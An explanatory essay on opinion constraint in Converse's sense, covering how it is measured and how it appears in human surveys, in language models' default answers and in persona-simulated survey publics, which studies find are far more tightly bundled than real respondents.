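# Do language models hold coherent bundles of views or issue-by-issue opinions?

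## What it means for opinions to hang together

In public opinion research, constraint is the degree to which knowing one of a person's opinions helps predict their others. When constraint is high, people hold their views in bundles, as when a party's programme combines a tax policy with an abortion policy. When it is low, they hold issue-by-issue opinions, which may be firm but do not predict one another. The American political scientist Philip Converse used the idea in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) to describe how differently politicians and ordinary voters organise their views. Researchers now study constraint in large language models. People consult these models about politics, and some social scientists use them as stand-ins for survey respondents, so it matters whether the models' opinions form a larger pattern.

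### Different ways to be moderate

Suppose a survey offers seven policies on each of four issues, running from 1 (far left) to 7 (far right). Anna picks 4 every time. Ben picks 1 on health care and taxes, and 7 on immigration and gun control. Both average 4. A third citizen who reverses all of Ben's answers disagrees with him as much as the scale allows, but also averages 4.

A person's lean is the average direction of their answers. All three citizens have the same lean, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how their opinions fit together. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that political scientists have often missed this because they compress many answers into one ideology score and treat it as a summary of what a person wants. The problem is worse with yes-or-no questions. A legislator who is mildly conservative on every issue gets the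 most conservative score possible, while a voter with one extreme left-wing view and one extreme right-wing view, whom Broockman calls "ideologically mixed", lands in the middle. In his own surveys, which covered twelve issues on a seven-point scale, about 30 per cent of Americans gave one of the two most left-wing answers on the typical question, but almost nobody averaged that far left.

He also gives an example about judging a politician. Five voters each hold some liberal and some conservative views, arranged so that a majority is liberal on each of five issues. Their representative votes with the majority all five times. On an ideology scale, this representative is to the left of every constituent and looks badly out of touch. The representative could improve the score by voting against the majority on a couple of issues, no matter which.

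A respondent can also end up in the middle by having no real opinions. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, separate three types of apparent moderate: the genuine centrist, the inattentive respondent who answers more or less at random, and the person with real but idiosyncratic views, whom they call a "Conversian". Centrists also give a mix of liberal and conservative answers, but in a predictable way. A centrist may oppose both raising the American minimum wage to $20 an hour, which counts as a conservative answer, and cutting it to $5, which counts as a liberal one. An inattentive respondent might support both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15.

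Researchers disagree about how many voters belong to each type. Fowler and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the three types to large American surveys, and it placed most people on a single liberal–conservative line, many of them near its centre. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, object that the model is biased toward this result. It lets ideological voters fall anywhere along a line but assumes that all idiosyncratic voters share a single profile, represented by a point. More people will usually be close to a line than close to a point, whatever their politics. If the shared profile is left on economics and right on social questions, the model places people with the opposite mixture on the line, often near the middle, where they are mistaken for centrists. This objection is hard to answer, although it does not establish how many centrists there are.

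A language model can appear moderate overall while holding strong liberal views on some issues and strong conservative views on others, which a study that reported only its overall lean would miss. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that moderate overall positions often came from strong views that offset one another. Mistral Large, for instance, took liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion, but a strongly conservative one on policing.

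### Converse's definition

Converse defined a belief system as a configuration of ideas and attitudes held together by some kind of constraint, or "functional interdependence". He gave constraint two meanings, which later work has not always distinguished.

Static constraint is how well some of a person's opinions predict their others at one moment. If someone opposes expanding Social Security, the American state pension, an observer may guess that this person is a conservative who also opposes nationalising industries and steeply progressive income taxes. The more often such guesses are right, the higher the static constraint. Researchers usually measure it as the correlation between opinions across many respondents.

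Dynamic constraint means that when one opinion changes, related opinions have to change too. Converse imagines someone who strongly favours a policy and also likes a party that supports it. If the party then turns against the policy and the person can no longer deny it, they must either like the party less or change their position on the policy. Whichever opinion changes was the less central of the two.

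High static constraint does not imply high dynamic constraint. Two opinions can correlate because some third thing produced both, in which case changing one will not change the other. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, ran experiments in which changing people's opinions on one issue had little or no effect on their opinions on others, even among people whose opinions correlated strongly.

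As for where constraint comes from, Converse named logic, psychology and society, and thought that logic mattered least and society most.

Converse's example of logical constraint is the government budget. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower revenue and a better balance. Yet many people did, or came close, since Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes. Logic constrains opinions only if the person thinks about them together. Converse cites an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, who scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long student questionnaire without pointing out the connection. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers were measurably less inconsistent. Having the ideas in mind at about the same time seems to have been enough to reduce the inconsistency.

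Psychological constraint is looser. A general attitude, such as the social Darwinist's faith in the survival of the fittest, can hold together many specific opinions that do not strictly follow from it. People who share the belief system experience it as logical, but outsiders may be baffled by it. The Shakers, an American religious sect, practised celibacy, plain dress and common ownership, and withdrew from worldly politics. They also loved machinery, and their labour-saving inventions included a prototype of the washing machine. A visitor who knew the Amish would have expected them to shun machinery.

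Social constraint works in two ways. First, people in the same position in society share interests and information, so they come to share combinations of opinions, and find reasons for the combination afterwards. These alliances can shift. The American temperance movement seemed a natural partner of the small-town right by Converse's day, but it had worked closely with the urban left some eighty years earlier. Second, belief systems spread by diffusion: a tiny number of people put them together, and everyone else receives them in "packages". Knowledge of *what goes with what* spreads most easily, while knowledge of *why* is more complicated and mostly gets lost. Converse expected that a large majority of Americans had picked up the notion that Communists are atheists, but that hardly any could have explained the connection.

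Some people never learn which opinions are supposed to go together. One man in Converse's interviews called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich, and he was a working man. Yet he felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse suspected that the man would have answered differently if somebody had told him what good Socialists were supposed to think.

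That man lacked information, which is hardly a language model's problem. A model has learned from a vast amount of text in which other people's packages of opinions appear repeatedly. On Converse's account, one might therefore expect its opinions to be very tightly constrained. But models lack several of the pressures that push people towards consistency. Aldahoul and colleagues list the discomfort of holding conflicting views, loyalty to a group, and the embarrassment of contradicting oneself in public. They attribute whatever consistency a model shows to its training data, the network's learned structure, and later training that rewards reasonable-sounding answers. So the theory of mass opinion does not give a firm prediction here, and much also depends on what one means by "model".

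### Who is answering

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or part of a word. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of work that applies psychological tests to these systems, write this as

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To produce an answer, the computer picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

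A base model has had only the initial training, in which it learned to continue books, articles and web pages. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further, changing $\theta$, often with people's ratings of its output, so that it answers as an assistant. A persona prompt is an instruction, placed before the question, to answer as a described person. It changes $x_{<t}$ but not $\theta$. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gives the example of a 45-year-old White man who is a strong Republican. If a researcher prompts one model with hundreds of such descriptions, the answers form a simulated public.

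The respondent to the questionnaire can therefore be a base model, an assistant giving its default answers, one model playing many people, or a set of many models that a researcher treats as a sample.

A base model may not answer as a single respondent, because it continues a survey question as some plausible document would, and the web contains all sorts of documents. Aldahoul and colleagues put American policy questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The base versions mostly came out near the political centre, with a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative positions. Their most frequent answers mostly stayed the same when the order of the options changed, so the mix was not just noise. The researchers dropped a fourth base model because it supported everything when "support" came first and opposed everything when "oppose" came first. The instruction-tuned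 versions were clearly further left, and their answers were about as one-sided as those of strong partisans. Three pairs of models is a small sample, but it is reason enough to specify the version when asking what a model thinks.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires it, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a model's default answers, given when nobody has assigned it a particular person to play, would mostly be the Assistant's opinions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

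Static constraint also can't be measured from an assistant's default answers alone, because it is a correlation across respondents and the assistant is only one respondent. A researcher can check whether the answers all fall on the same side, but this is weak evidence for a bundle, since training could have shifted each answer to the left separately. Stronger evidence would come from changing one of the assistant's opinions and seeing whether others change too.

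A simulated public contains many people, so the correlations between their opinions are easy to compute. These correlations measure how the model connects a description of a person with that person's opinions. Bang and colleagues find that the opinions of simulated citizens are much more strongly correlated than those of real ones. But we can't infer the model's own opinions from this, just as we can't infer how a novelist votes from her convincing Republican and Democratic characters. A model could simulate a rigidly partisan public and still hold a jumble of unrelated positions when it speaks as the Assistant.

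Treating many models as a sample avoids this problem, because each contributes its own answers. But the models are not independent. Different companies train on much of the same text, and some models are modified copies of others, so 43 models may amount to fewer than 43 separate opinions. Their answers may also vary little. When Aldahoul and colleagues placed models on a scale with American voters, every model fell on the Democratic side. If nearly all models agree, correlations between their answers depend on the few that differ.

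### In what sense a model has opinions

In most of this research, "opinion" has a behavioural sense: a model holds an opinion if it expresses a stable position when asked repeatedly. Aldahoul and colleagues compare this with how political scientists study legislators' votes without claiming to see the convictions behind them. When Ye and colleagues describe a model's personality or values, they likewise mean only systematic patterns of response. A different role or instruction can bring out different positions, so a model's opinion in this sense is always specific to a context, such as "when answering as an American voter".

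Whether a model also *believes* what it expresses is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about it. One argument that it does is that models know Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) replies that carrying information is not enough, and that even a state which represents the world need not be a belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) shows that the answer depends heavily on one's theory of belief. Interpretationists hold, roughly, that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it explains its behaviour better than treating it as a mere mechanism. By that standard, the paper concludes that language agents (systems built around a language model) have beliefs. For representationalists, the answer depends on whether the system has the right kind of internal state. Behavioural evidence matters mainly under the interpretationist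 view, and it has been getting stronger. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models behave coherently enough for descriptions of their beliefs to predict what they do, which was not reliably true of early models.

Researchers can measure static constraint without deciding whether a language model has a point of view, because they only need to check whether one expressed position helps to predict another. Dynamic constraint is harder to apply, because Converse defined it by the changes that a new opinion would "psychologically require, from the point of view of the actor", and it is unclear whether a model has a point of view in the sense he intended. Researchers can still change one of a model's expressed positions and record which others change.

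## How constraint is measured and how much of it people show

To measure static constraint, a researcher starts with a table that has one row per respondent and one column per question. The researcher codes the answers so that a higher number always means, for example, a more conservative position, and then measures how well one column predicts another. Several statistics can be used for this, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same table.

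### From a table of answers to a number

The basic quantity is the correlation between the answers on issue $i$ and the answers on issue $j$:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x_i, x_j)}{s_i\, s_j}$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive when people who score above average on one issue tend to score above average on the other. Dividing by the standard deviations $s_i$ and $s_j$ rescales it to between −1 and 1. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. A correlation of 0.40 explains 16 per cent of the variation, and one of 0.10 explains 1 per cent.

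A survey with $k$ issues has $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of issues. The mean absolute correlation averages over all of them and ignores the signs:

$$\overline{|r|} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}|r_{ij}|$$

Ignoring the signs makes sense because a strong negative correlation is as useful for prediction as a strong positive one, but it also means that chance correlations no longer cancel out. If 1,000 people hold unrelated opinions, the mean absolute correlation between those opinions will still be about 0.025. With 43 respondents, the number of models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared, it will be about 0.12.

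Survey answers are also coarse, which weakens correlations. The polychoric correlation tries to undo this. It assumes that each answer reflects a position on a hidden continuous scale, that the two hidden positions jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that a respondent picks option $a$ when their position falls between two thresholds, $\tau_{a-1}$ and $\tau_a$. A computer then looks for the hidden correlation $\rho$ that best reproduces how often each pair of answers occurs:

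$$P(x_i=a,\;x_j=b)=\int_{\tau_{a-1}}^{\tau_a}\int_{\kappa_{b-1}}^{\kappa_b}\phi(u,v;\rho)\,dv\,du$$

Here $\phi$ is the two-variable normal density and the $\kappa$'s are the thresholds for the other question. Suppose two yes-or-no questions each split the public in half, and the hidden positions correlate at 0.50. The ordinary correlation between the answers is only 0.33, while the polychoric correlation is 0.50. The polychoric correlation is better if the normality assumption is right, but we can't check that assumption with only two yes-or-no questions.

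Other measures use the whole matrix of correlations, $R$, at once. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most between respondents, then the next such sum that does not correlate with the first, and so on. The variances of these sums are the eigenvalues of $R$, written $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_k$. They add up to $k$ when every question has a variance of 1. The share of variance on the first principal component is

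$$\frac{\lambda_1}{k}$$

This share would be 100 per cent if everyone's answers followed from their position on a single left–right line, and $1/k$ if the answers were unrelated.

The participation ratio uses all the eigenvalues to estimate the number of effective dimensions, meaning the number of independent directions in which respondents differ:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

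The number of dimensions equals $k$ for unrelated answers and 1 for perfectly correlated ones. In the right-hand version, $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation, so a few strong correlations lower the number more than many weak ones do.

There is also a measure based on the determinant of $R$, which is the product of the eigenvalues. The determinant is 1 when the answers are unrelated and 0 when at least one answer follows exactly from the others. One common version turns this into a score for dependence:

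$$1-\det(R)^{1/k}$$

The root keeps long questionnaires from scoring higher merely because they are long. One weakness is that two identical questions will push the measure all the way to 1, even if the other eight have nothing in common.

If every pair of ten questions correlates at the same value $r$, the first eigenvalue is $1+9r$ and the other nine are each $1-r$. At $r=0.10$, the first is 1.9 and the others are 0.9. The first component then accounts for 1.9/10, or 19 per cent, of the variance, and there are $100/(1.9^2+9\times0.9^2)=100/10.9$, or about 9.2, effective dimensions. At $r=0.40$, the eigenvalues are 4.6 and 0.6, so the first component accounts for 46 per cent of the variance and there are $100/24.4$, or about 4.1, effective dimensions.

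| | Every pair at 0.10 | Every pair at 0.40 | Two unrelated blocks of five, 0.90 within each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute correlation | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Share on first component | 19% | 46% | 46% |
| Effective dimensions | 9.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Determinant-based dependence | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.78 |

The last column describes a public whose five economic opinions almost determine one another, as do its five social opinions, but whose economic and social opinions are unrelated. Its mean correlation and the first component's share of the variance are the same as for the public in the middle column, which has one weak left–right dimension. By the other two measures, it is far more constrained, which is true within each subject, but a citizen's view on taxes would not help predict their view on abortion. The second component shows the difference between the two publics, since it accounts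 for 46 per cent of the variance in the last column and 6 per cent in the middle one.

The share of variance on the first component also depends on the number of questions. Four questions that correlate with one another at 0.10 give a share of 33 per cent, while ten give 19 per cent, although the degree of constraint is the same. Small samples also inflate the share. If 43 respondents gave unrelated answers to ten questions, the first component would account for nearly a fifth of the variance by chance.

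A belief network is a way to see the pattern that a single number hides. Each issue is a point, and the researcher draws a line between two issues if they correlate, with a thicker line for a stronger correlation. The two-block public would appear as two separate clusters. Many networks use partial correlations, which measure how strongly two issues correlate when all the others stay fixed. With $P=R^{-1}$, the inverse of the correlation matrix, the partial correlation is

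$$r_{ij\cdot\text{rest}} = -\frac{P_{ij}}{\sqrt{P_{ii}P_{jj}}}$$

In the public where every pair correlates at 0.40, each partial correlation is only about 0.10, because the other eight opinions already account for most of what any two share. Thin lines in such a network therefore don't mean weak constraint. The best-connected issue also isn't necessarily the most central in Converse's sense, because he defined centrality by which opinion a person keeps when two conflict, and correlations taken at one moment can't show that.

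### How noisy answers hide constraint

People misread questions, or waver between "agree" and "strongly agree". The usual way to model this is to write an answer as $x=t+e$, where $t$ is the person's stable opinion and $e$ is an error unrelated to anything else. The reliability of a question is the share of the variance in answers that comes from $t$. Independent errors do not change the covariance between two questions, on average, but they do increase the standard deviations in the denominator of the correlation. It follows that

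$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_i \times \text{rel}_j}$$

If two questions each have a reliability of 0.50, an observed correlation of 0.20 between them implies a true correlation of $0.20/\sqrt{0.50\times0.50}=0.40$. In the ten-question example, this much measurement error would make a public with 4.1 effective dimensions appear to have 7.4, and would reduce the first component's share of the variance from 46 per cent to 28.

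A lot therefore depends on the reliability figure. The simplest estimate is test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. But this correlation also falls when people really change their minds. A third interview helps, because real changes accumulate over time while noise affects every interview equally. If reliability stays constant and later changes of mind do not depend on earlier ones, then

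$$\text{rel} = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. Suppose neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.50. If the first and third also correlate at 0.50, reliability is 0.50 and nobody has really changed. If the first and third correlate at only 0.25, reliability is 1 and all the movement is real.

Estimates of reliability differ enough to change the corrected correlation noticeably. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* finds that, on average, 76 per cent of the variance in answers to issue questions is valid and 23 per cent is random error. If both questions had a reliability of 0.76, correcting for measurement error would raise the observed correlation of 0.20 only to 0.26.

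The correction also assumes that errors on different questions are independent. A respondent who agrees with every statement makes the same error repeatedly, which can produce a correlation between unrelated opinions. The same study found that this habit contributed little error in its data, but it could be a bigger problem with other respondents, so it is worth checking for before correcting a correlation upward.

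### Politicians and voters in 1958

The best-known measurement of constraint is Converse's comparison of candidates for the United States Congress in 1958 with a national sample of citizens. He asked both groups about employment, federal aid to education, housing, racial discrimination in hiring, and several foreign policy questions. His measure was the tau-gamma coefficient, which resembles a correlation but suits ranked answers. These are the averages, with signs ignored:

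| Average association | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between issues and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The candidates' opinions on domestic policy predicted their opinions on foreign policy slightly better than the public's opinions on one domestic issue predicted their opinions on another. The public's party preferences were almost unrelated to their opinions on issues. Converse remarked that textbooks advise against running a factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, on a table of correlations like the public's.

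The correlations also differed in direction. Among candidates, support for federal aid to education went with an internationalist foreign policy, as newspaper readers of the time would have expected. Among the public, supporters of federal aid tended to be less internationalist. The public sample included the usual share of well-informed people, so the rest must have had even less constraint than the averages suggest.

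Noise alone could explain the gap on domestic issues if the public's answers were less than half as reliable as the candidates', assuming the coefficients shrink in about the same way as correlations. Reliability would have to differ that much to turn 0.53 into 0.23, which is a large difference but not an absurd one. Some of the gap may also come from the questionnaire, because the two groups answered somewhat different questions and small changes of wording can alter answers considerably. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, points out that Converse had to revise his questions for the politicians, who found the simplistic originals hard to answer.

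### Is the noise in the question or in the person?

Achen argues more broadly that survey questions are vague, and that a person with a stable opinion may answer a vague question differently on different days. He estimated how much error this adds and applied the estimate to the data behind Converse's conclusions. Nearly all the apparent inconsistency came from the questions. The corrected correlations between issues were relatively high, and highest between the two civil rights questions and between the two on foreign aid and isolationism. Within each of these pairs, a consistent liberal had to agree with one statement and disagree with the other, so a habit of agreeing with everything can't explain the high correlations.

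Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged many questions on the same subject and also found stable opinions across most of the public, at least within broad areas of policy. Averaging reduces measurement error. If four answers have independent errors, their average has a quarter of the error variance of a single answer.

However, a correction for unreliability removes noise whatever its cause. Suppose everybody in one country has real opinions on two issues, these correlate at 0.40, and the questions have a reliability of 0.50. The observed correlation is 0.20, which the correction raises to 0.40. In a second country the questions are perfect, but only half the people have opinions, which also correlate at 0.40, and the other half answer at random. The observed correlation is again 0.20 and the test-retest correlation is 0.50, so the corrected correlation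 is also 0.40. That figure describes everyone in the first country but only half the population in the second.

Converse believed he was seeing something like the second country. Zaller and Feldman (1992) offered an account between the two, in which people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. On this account, the randomness is in the person, but the person isn't making up the answer.

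Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tested these accounts against each other. If vague questions cause the instability, it should appear in everyone's answers, but if it comes from not having absorbed the parties' packages of opinions, it should be concentrated among people who don't know them. Some surveys ask respondents to place themselves and the parties or candidates on the same policy scales. The researchers counted respondents as knowing what goes with what on an issue if, in both interviews, those respondents placed the more liberal party or candidate to the left of the more conservative one.

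In an American panel interviewed in 1972 and 1976, averaging the answers to four economic questions raised the correlation between the two interviews from 0.43 for a single question to 0.61, an increase Ansolabehere and colleagues would expect. The correlation varied little with general political knowledge. But on the averaged scale, it was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 among those who placed them correctly on none. Across six American and British panels with four-question scales, the average correlations for these two groups were 0.82 and 0.34.

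Freeder and colleagues compared each respondent's answers across issues, to rule out the possibility that attentive people simply do better on every part of a survey. A person was more likely to stay on the same side of an issue if they had placed the parties correctly on it. This is strong evidence against a pure measurement-error account, but a respondent who finds a particular question confusing may both misplace the parties on it and give an unstable answer.

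They estimate that only about 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues, mainly people who know which positions go together and agree with their party. Coppock and Green cite this as the share of the public whose opinions are constrained in the static sense. Stability and constraint overlap here because these people have mostly adopted a party's bundle of views. But stability is not itself a measure of constraint, since someone could hold an unusual mixture of views for decades.

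The two camps in this debate partly measure different things. Averaging shows that people have real leanings within a subject such as economics, but their views on one subject may still be only weakly linked to their views on another.

### Better-sorted parties, unchanged opinions

Converse's figures come from 1958, and American parties have moved much further apart since then. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, checked whether the public's opinions had become more tightly connected as a result. They took 47 questions from the American National Election Studies from 1972 to 2004 and tracked how strongly each issue correlated with party identification, separately from how strongly the issues correlated with each other.

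The average correlation between an issue and party identification was 0.17 and rose by about 0.05 per decade. The correlations between issues stayed low and barely changed. Baldassarri and Gelman conclude that voters had mostly changed their party identification rather than their opinions, because the parties had become easier to tell apart and people could more easily pick the one that suited them.

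Opinions can line up with parties while barely lining up with each other when their correlations with party are this low. If party were the only thing linking two issues, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with party. If both of those were 0.17, the two issues would correlate at about 0.03. Raising both to 0.27 over twenty years would increase that only to about 0.07.

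Individual voters' views were only loosely bundled. In 2004, 40 per cent of respondents called themselves Republicans, but only 6 per cent of all respondents were Republicans who also called themselves conservative and took the conservative side on abortion, affirmative action and health insurance.

Stronger correlations between views on different issues can polarise a population even if nobody's view on any single issue becomes more extreme. Baldassarri and Gelman imagine a population split evenly between people who prefer green and people who prefer yellow, and also evenly between those who prefer circles and those who prefer triangles. If the two preferences are unrelated, a quarter of the people want each combination. If they correlate perfectly, half want green circles, half want yellow triangles, and the two camps share neither preference. A poll on colour alone or shape alone would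 show an even split in both cases.

The amount of constraint people show may have changed since 2004. Coppock and Green note several studies that find more constraint than in Converse's day, although one finds the increase only among politically interested and active people. In *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems* (2019), Wattenberg argues that the way ordinary Americans think about politics has changed dramatically since 2000.

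### The United States as an outlier

Most of this research is about Americans. In *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) combined nine international survey programmes with 23 national election studies, covering 1.14 million people. The questions differed between surveys, so the researchers used the shared ones to link them all. They then used a statistical model to estimate each person's position on up to four scales, including social liberalism and economic left–right.

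Across the 83 countries where the correlation between social and economic positions could be computed, the median was −0.015. The United States had the highest of any, at +0.70, followed by Canada at +0.46 and Germany at +0.44. In most of the world, whether someone is socially liberal barely predicts their economic views.

Ibrahim and colleagues count 19 of the 83 countries as showing constraint, because social conservatism and right-wing economic views have a correlation above +0.1 there. In another 14 countries the correlation is below −0.1. It reaches −0.47 in Austria, so socially conservative Austrians tend to be on the economic left. By Converse's definition this is constraint too, since one opinion helps to predict the other. Counting both directions gives 33 countries and leaves 50 with almost no connection between the two.

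The American +0.70 looks hard to reconcile with the low correlations that Baldassarri and Gelman found, but a correlation between two scales is a different quantity from a correlation between two questions. Suppose questions on the same subject correlate at $a$ and questions on different subjects at $b$. Two scales that each average $m$ questions will then correlate at

$$r_{\text{scales}} = \frac{m\,b}{1+(m-1)\,a}$$

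With $a=0.30$, $b=0.15$ and ten questions per scale, the result is 0.41. Combining questions into scales turns a weak correlation between single questions into a substantial one between scales, without any change in what people think. Part of the difference may also be real, since most of the surveys in the 141-country study date from the 2020s.

Noise does not seem to explain the near-zero median correlation. The two scales have overall reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.69, and correcting for this only changes the median from −0.015 to −0.021. But the same correction would raise the United States correlation to +0.97, which is almost perfect. More likely, reliability varies between countries, and the long American questionnaires measure opinions better than the average survey does. If so, measurement in some other countries is less reliable than the overall figures, and their correlations could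 be too low.

Two other features of the data support this suspicion. In many countries the economic scale rests on a single question about redistribution. The social questions also work differently in different regions. When the researchers refitted the model region by region, the weights of the social questions correlated at only 0.28 between regions. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that they compute each correlation within one country, where everyone faces similar questions. This protects against differences in average answers between countries, but a question that measures social liberalism badly in Kenya will still weaken the Kenyan correlation. The broad contrast between a few constrained publics and many unconstrained ones probably holds, but the exact figure for any one country is less reliable.

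Converse also expected constraint to be strongest among people who follow politics. Ibrahim and colleagues divided respondents in 74 countries into thirds by political interest. In the 11 countries that showed constraint, the median correlation rose from +0.12 in the least interested third to +0.20 in the middle and +0.36 in the most interested. In the other countries, it stayed close to zero in all three groups, so political interest seems to help people learn a bundle of views only where such a bundle exists.

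In the United States the three figures were +0.15, +0.30 and +0.54. All three are below the national figure of +0.70, so the two calculations presumably use different sets of respondents.

Across 80 countries, the correlation between the spread of party positions and the public's constraint was only +0.09. A stronger correlation would have suggested that the bundles come from the parties. With so few countries, the test could have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.31, so a modest effect remains possible.

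These results make it harder to call any respondent's opinions incoherent without saying what they are being compared to. If a simulated public's social and economic views did not correlate, that would be unusual among Americans but ordinary in most of the world.

### Why a single respondent has no correlation

Every figure in this section describes a population. Converse wrote that constraint can be measured "at least as an average among individuals", but an average can hide how individuals combine their views. Suppose social conservatism goes with right-wing economics in half of a country and, equally strongly, with left-wing economics in the other half. The national correlation will be zero, although most citizens may have good reasons for combining their views as they do.

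A single completed questionnaire, whether from a person or a language model, gives only one answer to each question. Because the answers to a question don't vary, the formula for the correlation between two questions becomes zero divided by zero, so the correlation and every measure built on it are undefined.

Asking the same model the same questions a thousand times would fill the table with a thousand rows, enough to calculate correlations. But in $x=t+e$, the model's stable position $t$ would be the same in every row, and only $e$ would vary. The correlations would therefore show how the model's random fluctuations on different questions vary together, not whether its stable position on taxes helps to predict its stable position on abortion.

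## How tightly opinions are bound in simulated publics

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early language model, descriptions of real participants in American surveys and had it answer as those people. Its answers reproduced many patterns in the real data, a property they called "algorithmic fidelity". The result raised the hope that models had learned which opinions go together in which parts of the population, so that researchers could study belief systems without interviewing anyone. Later tests have mostly found that these associations run in the right direction in simulated publics but are much too strong.

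### More constraint, fewer dimensions

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, had 28 models answer 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey of American adults as personas with assigned demographic traits. They estimated polychoric correlations for the simulated and real respondents, and measured constraint by the first principal component's share of the variance and a determinant-based score. The simulated publics were substantially more constrained than the real one. Their members differed too much along the leading dimension of American opinion, and they lacked some of the secondary dimensions, on which people with the same left–right position still disagree.

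Bang and colleagues compared simulated people with real respondents in three American surveys. Each simulated person had a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly among the simulated people as among the real ones. Between two separate samples of real people, the strength of these correlations differed by at most 8 per cent. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The simulations exaggerated both the differences between Democrats and Republicans and the similarity of members within each party.

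GPT-6.1-Sol, the one frontier model in the study, was the most extreme on all of these measures. Its figure of 4.6 comes from a single survey, on which the two smaller open models, Qwen and Gemma, scored 1.7 and 2.8. But GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one call and could see its earlier answers, while the other two answered each question separately. Some of its excess may come from that difference.

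Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, avoided this problem by asking each question in a separate call. They copied each of their 14,000 personas from a real European Social Survey participant in one of 28 countries. The persona listed the person's country, nine facts about their life, and how much they cared about 21 values such as equal treatment or following rules. It did not mention party or ideology. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions on subjects including trust, immigration, redistribution and climate change.

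The real participants' answers had 9.67 effective dimensions, compared with 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. These figures imply a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 among people and 0.36 to 0.38 in the simulated publics. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, found almost the same gap with different models and a different set of questions from the European Social Survey. The mean absolute correlation within countries was 0.19 among people and 0.36 for both Qwen and Llama.

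Robinson got those figures by asking for one simulated respondent per request. Researchers sometimes ask for dozens at once to save time. When Robinson asked for ten at once, the mean correlation rose to 0.46 for Qwen and 0.60 for Llama, but the ranking of the pairs from weakest to strongest still closely matched the human ranking.

The likely reason is that a model generating the tenth respondent has the other nine in its context. Robinson tested this by supplying the first nine respondents' answers and letting the model generate only the tenth. All ten profiles were identical. In one version, the supplied respondents who trusted parliament also trusted the courts. In the other, the same numbers were paired so that those who trusted parliament did not trust the courts. Across many tenth respondents, the correlation between the two kinds of trust was 0.99 for Qwen in the first version and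 −0.65 in the second. For Llama it fell from 0.73 to 0.04. Anyone who reports how tightly opinions are bound in a simulated public therefore needs to say how many respondents the model generated in each request.

Simulated opinions are also too tightly bound outside politics. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in a 68-question Lithuanian workplace survey, using the profiles of employees who had taken it. The models tended to get the direction of relationships right, but their answers were too coherent and varied too little. Of seven indirect paths between attitudes that showed no effect in the human data, four showed a significant effect in the simulated data. The best language model scored 0.81 for overall similarity to the human data. A purely statistical model fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the employees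 being simulated scored 0.89.

### The typical answer for a profile

Suchecki and Florès propose that a model gives roughly the answer that a typical person with the given profile would give. Real 47-year-old Polish women with 14 years of education would answer a question in different ways, but the simulated woman has almost no individual traits.

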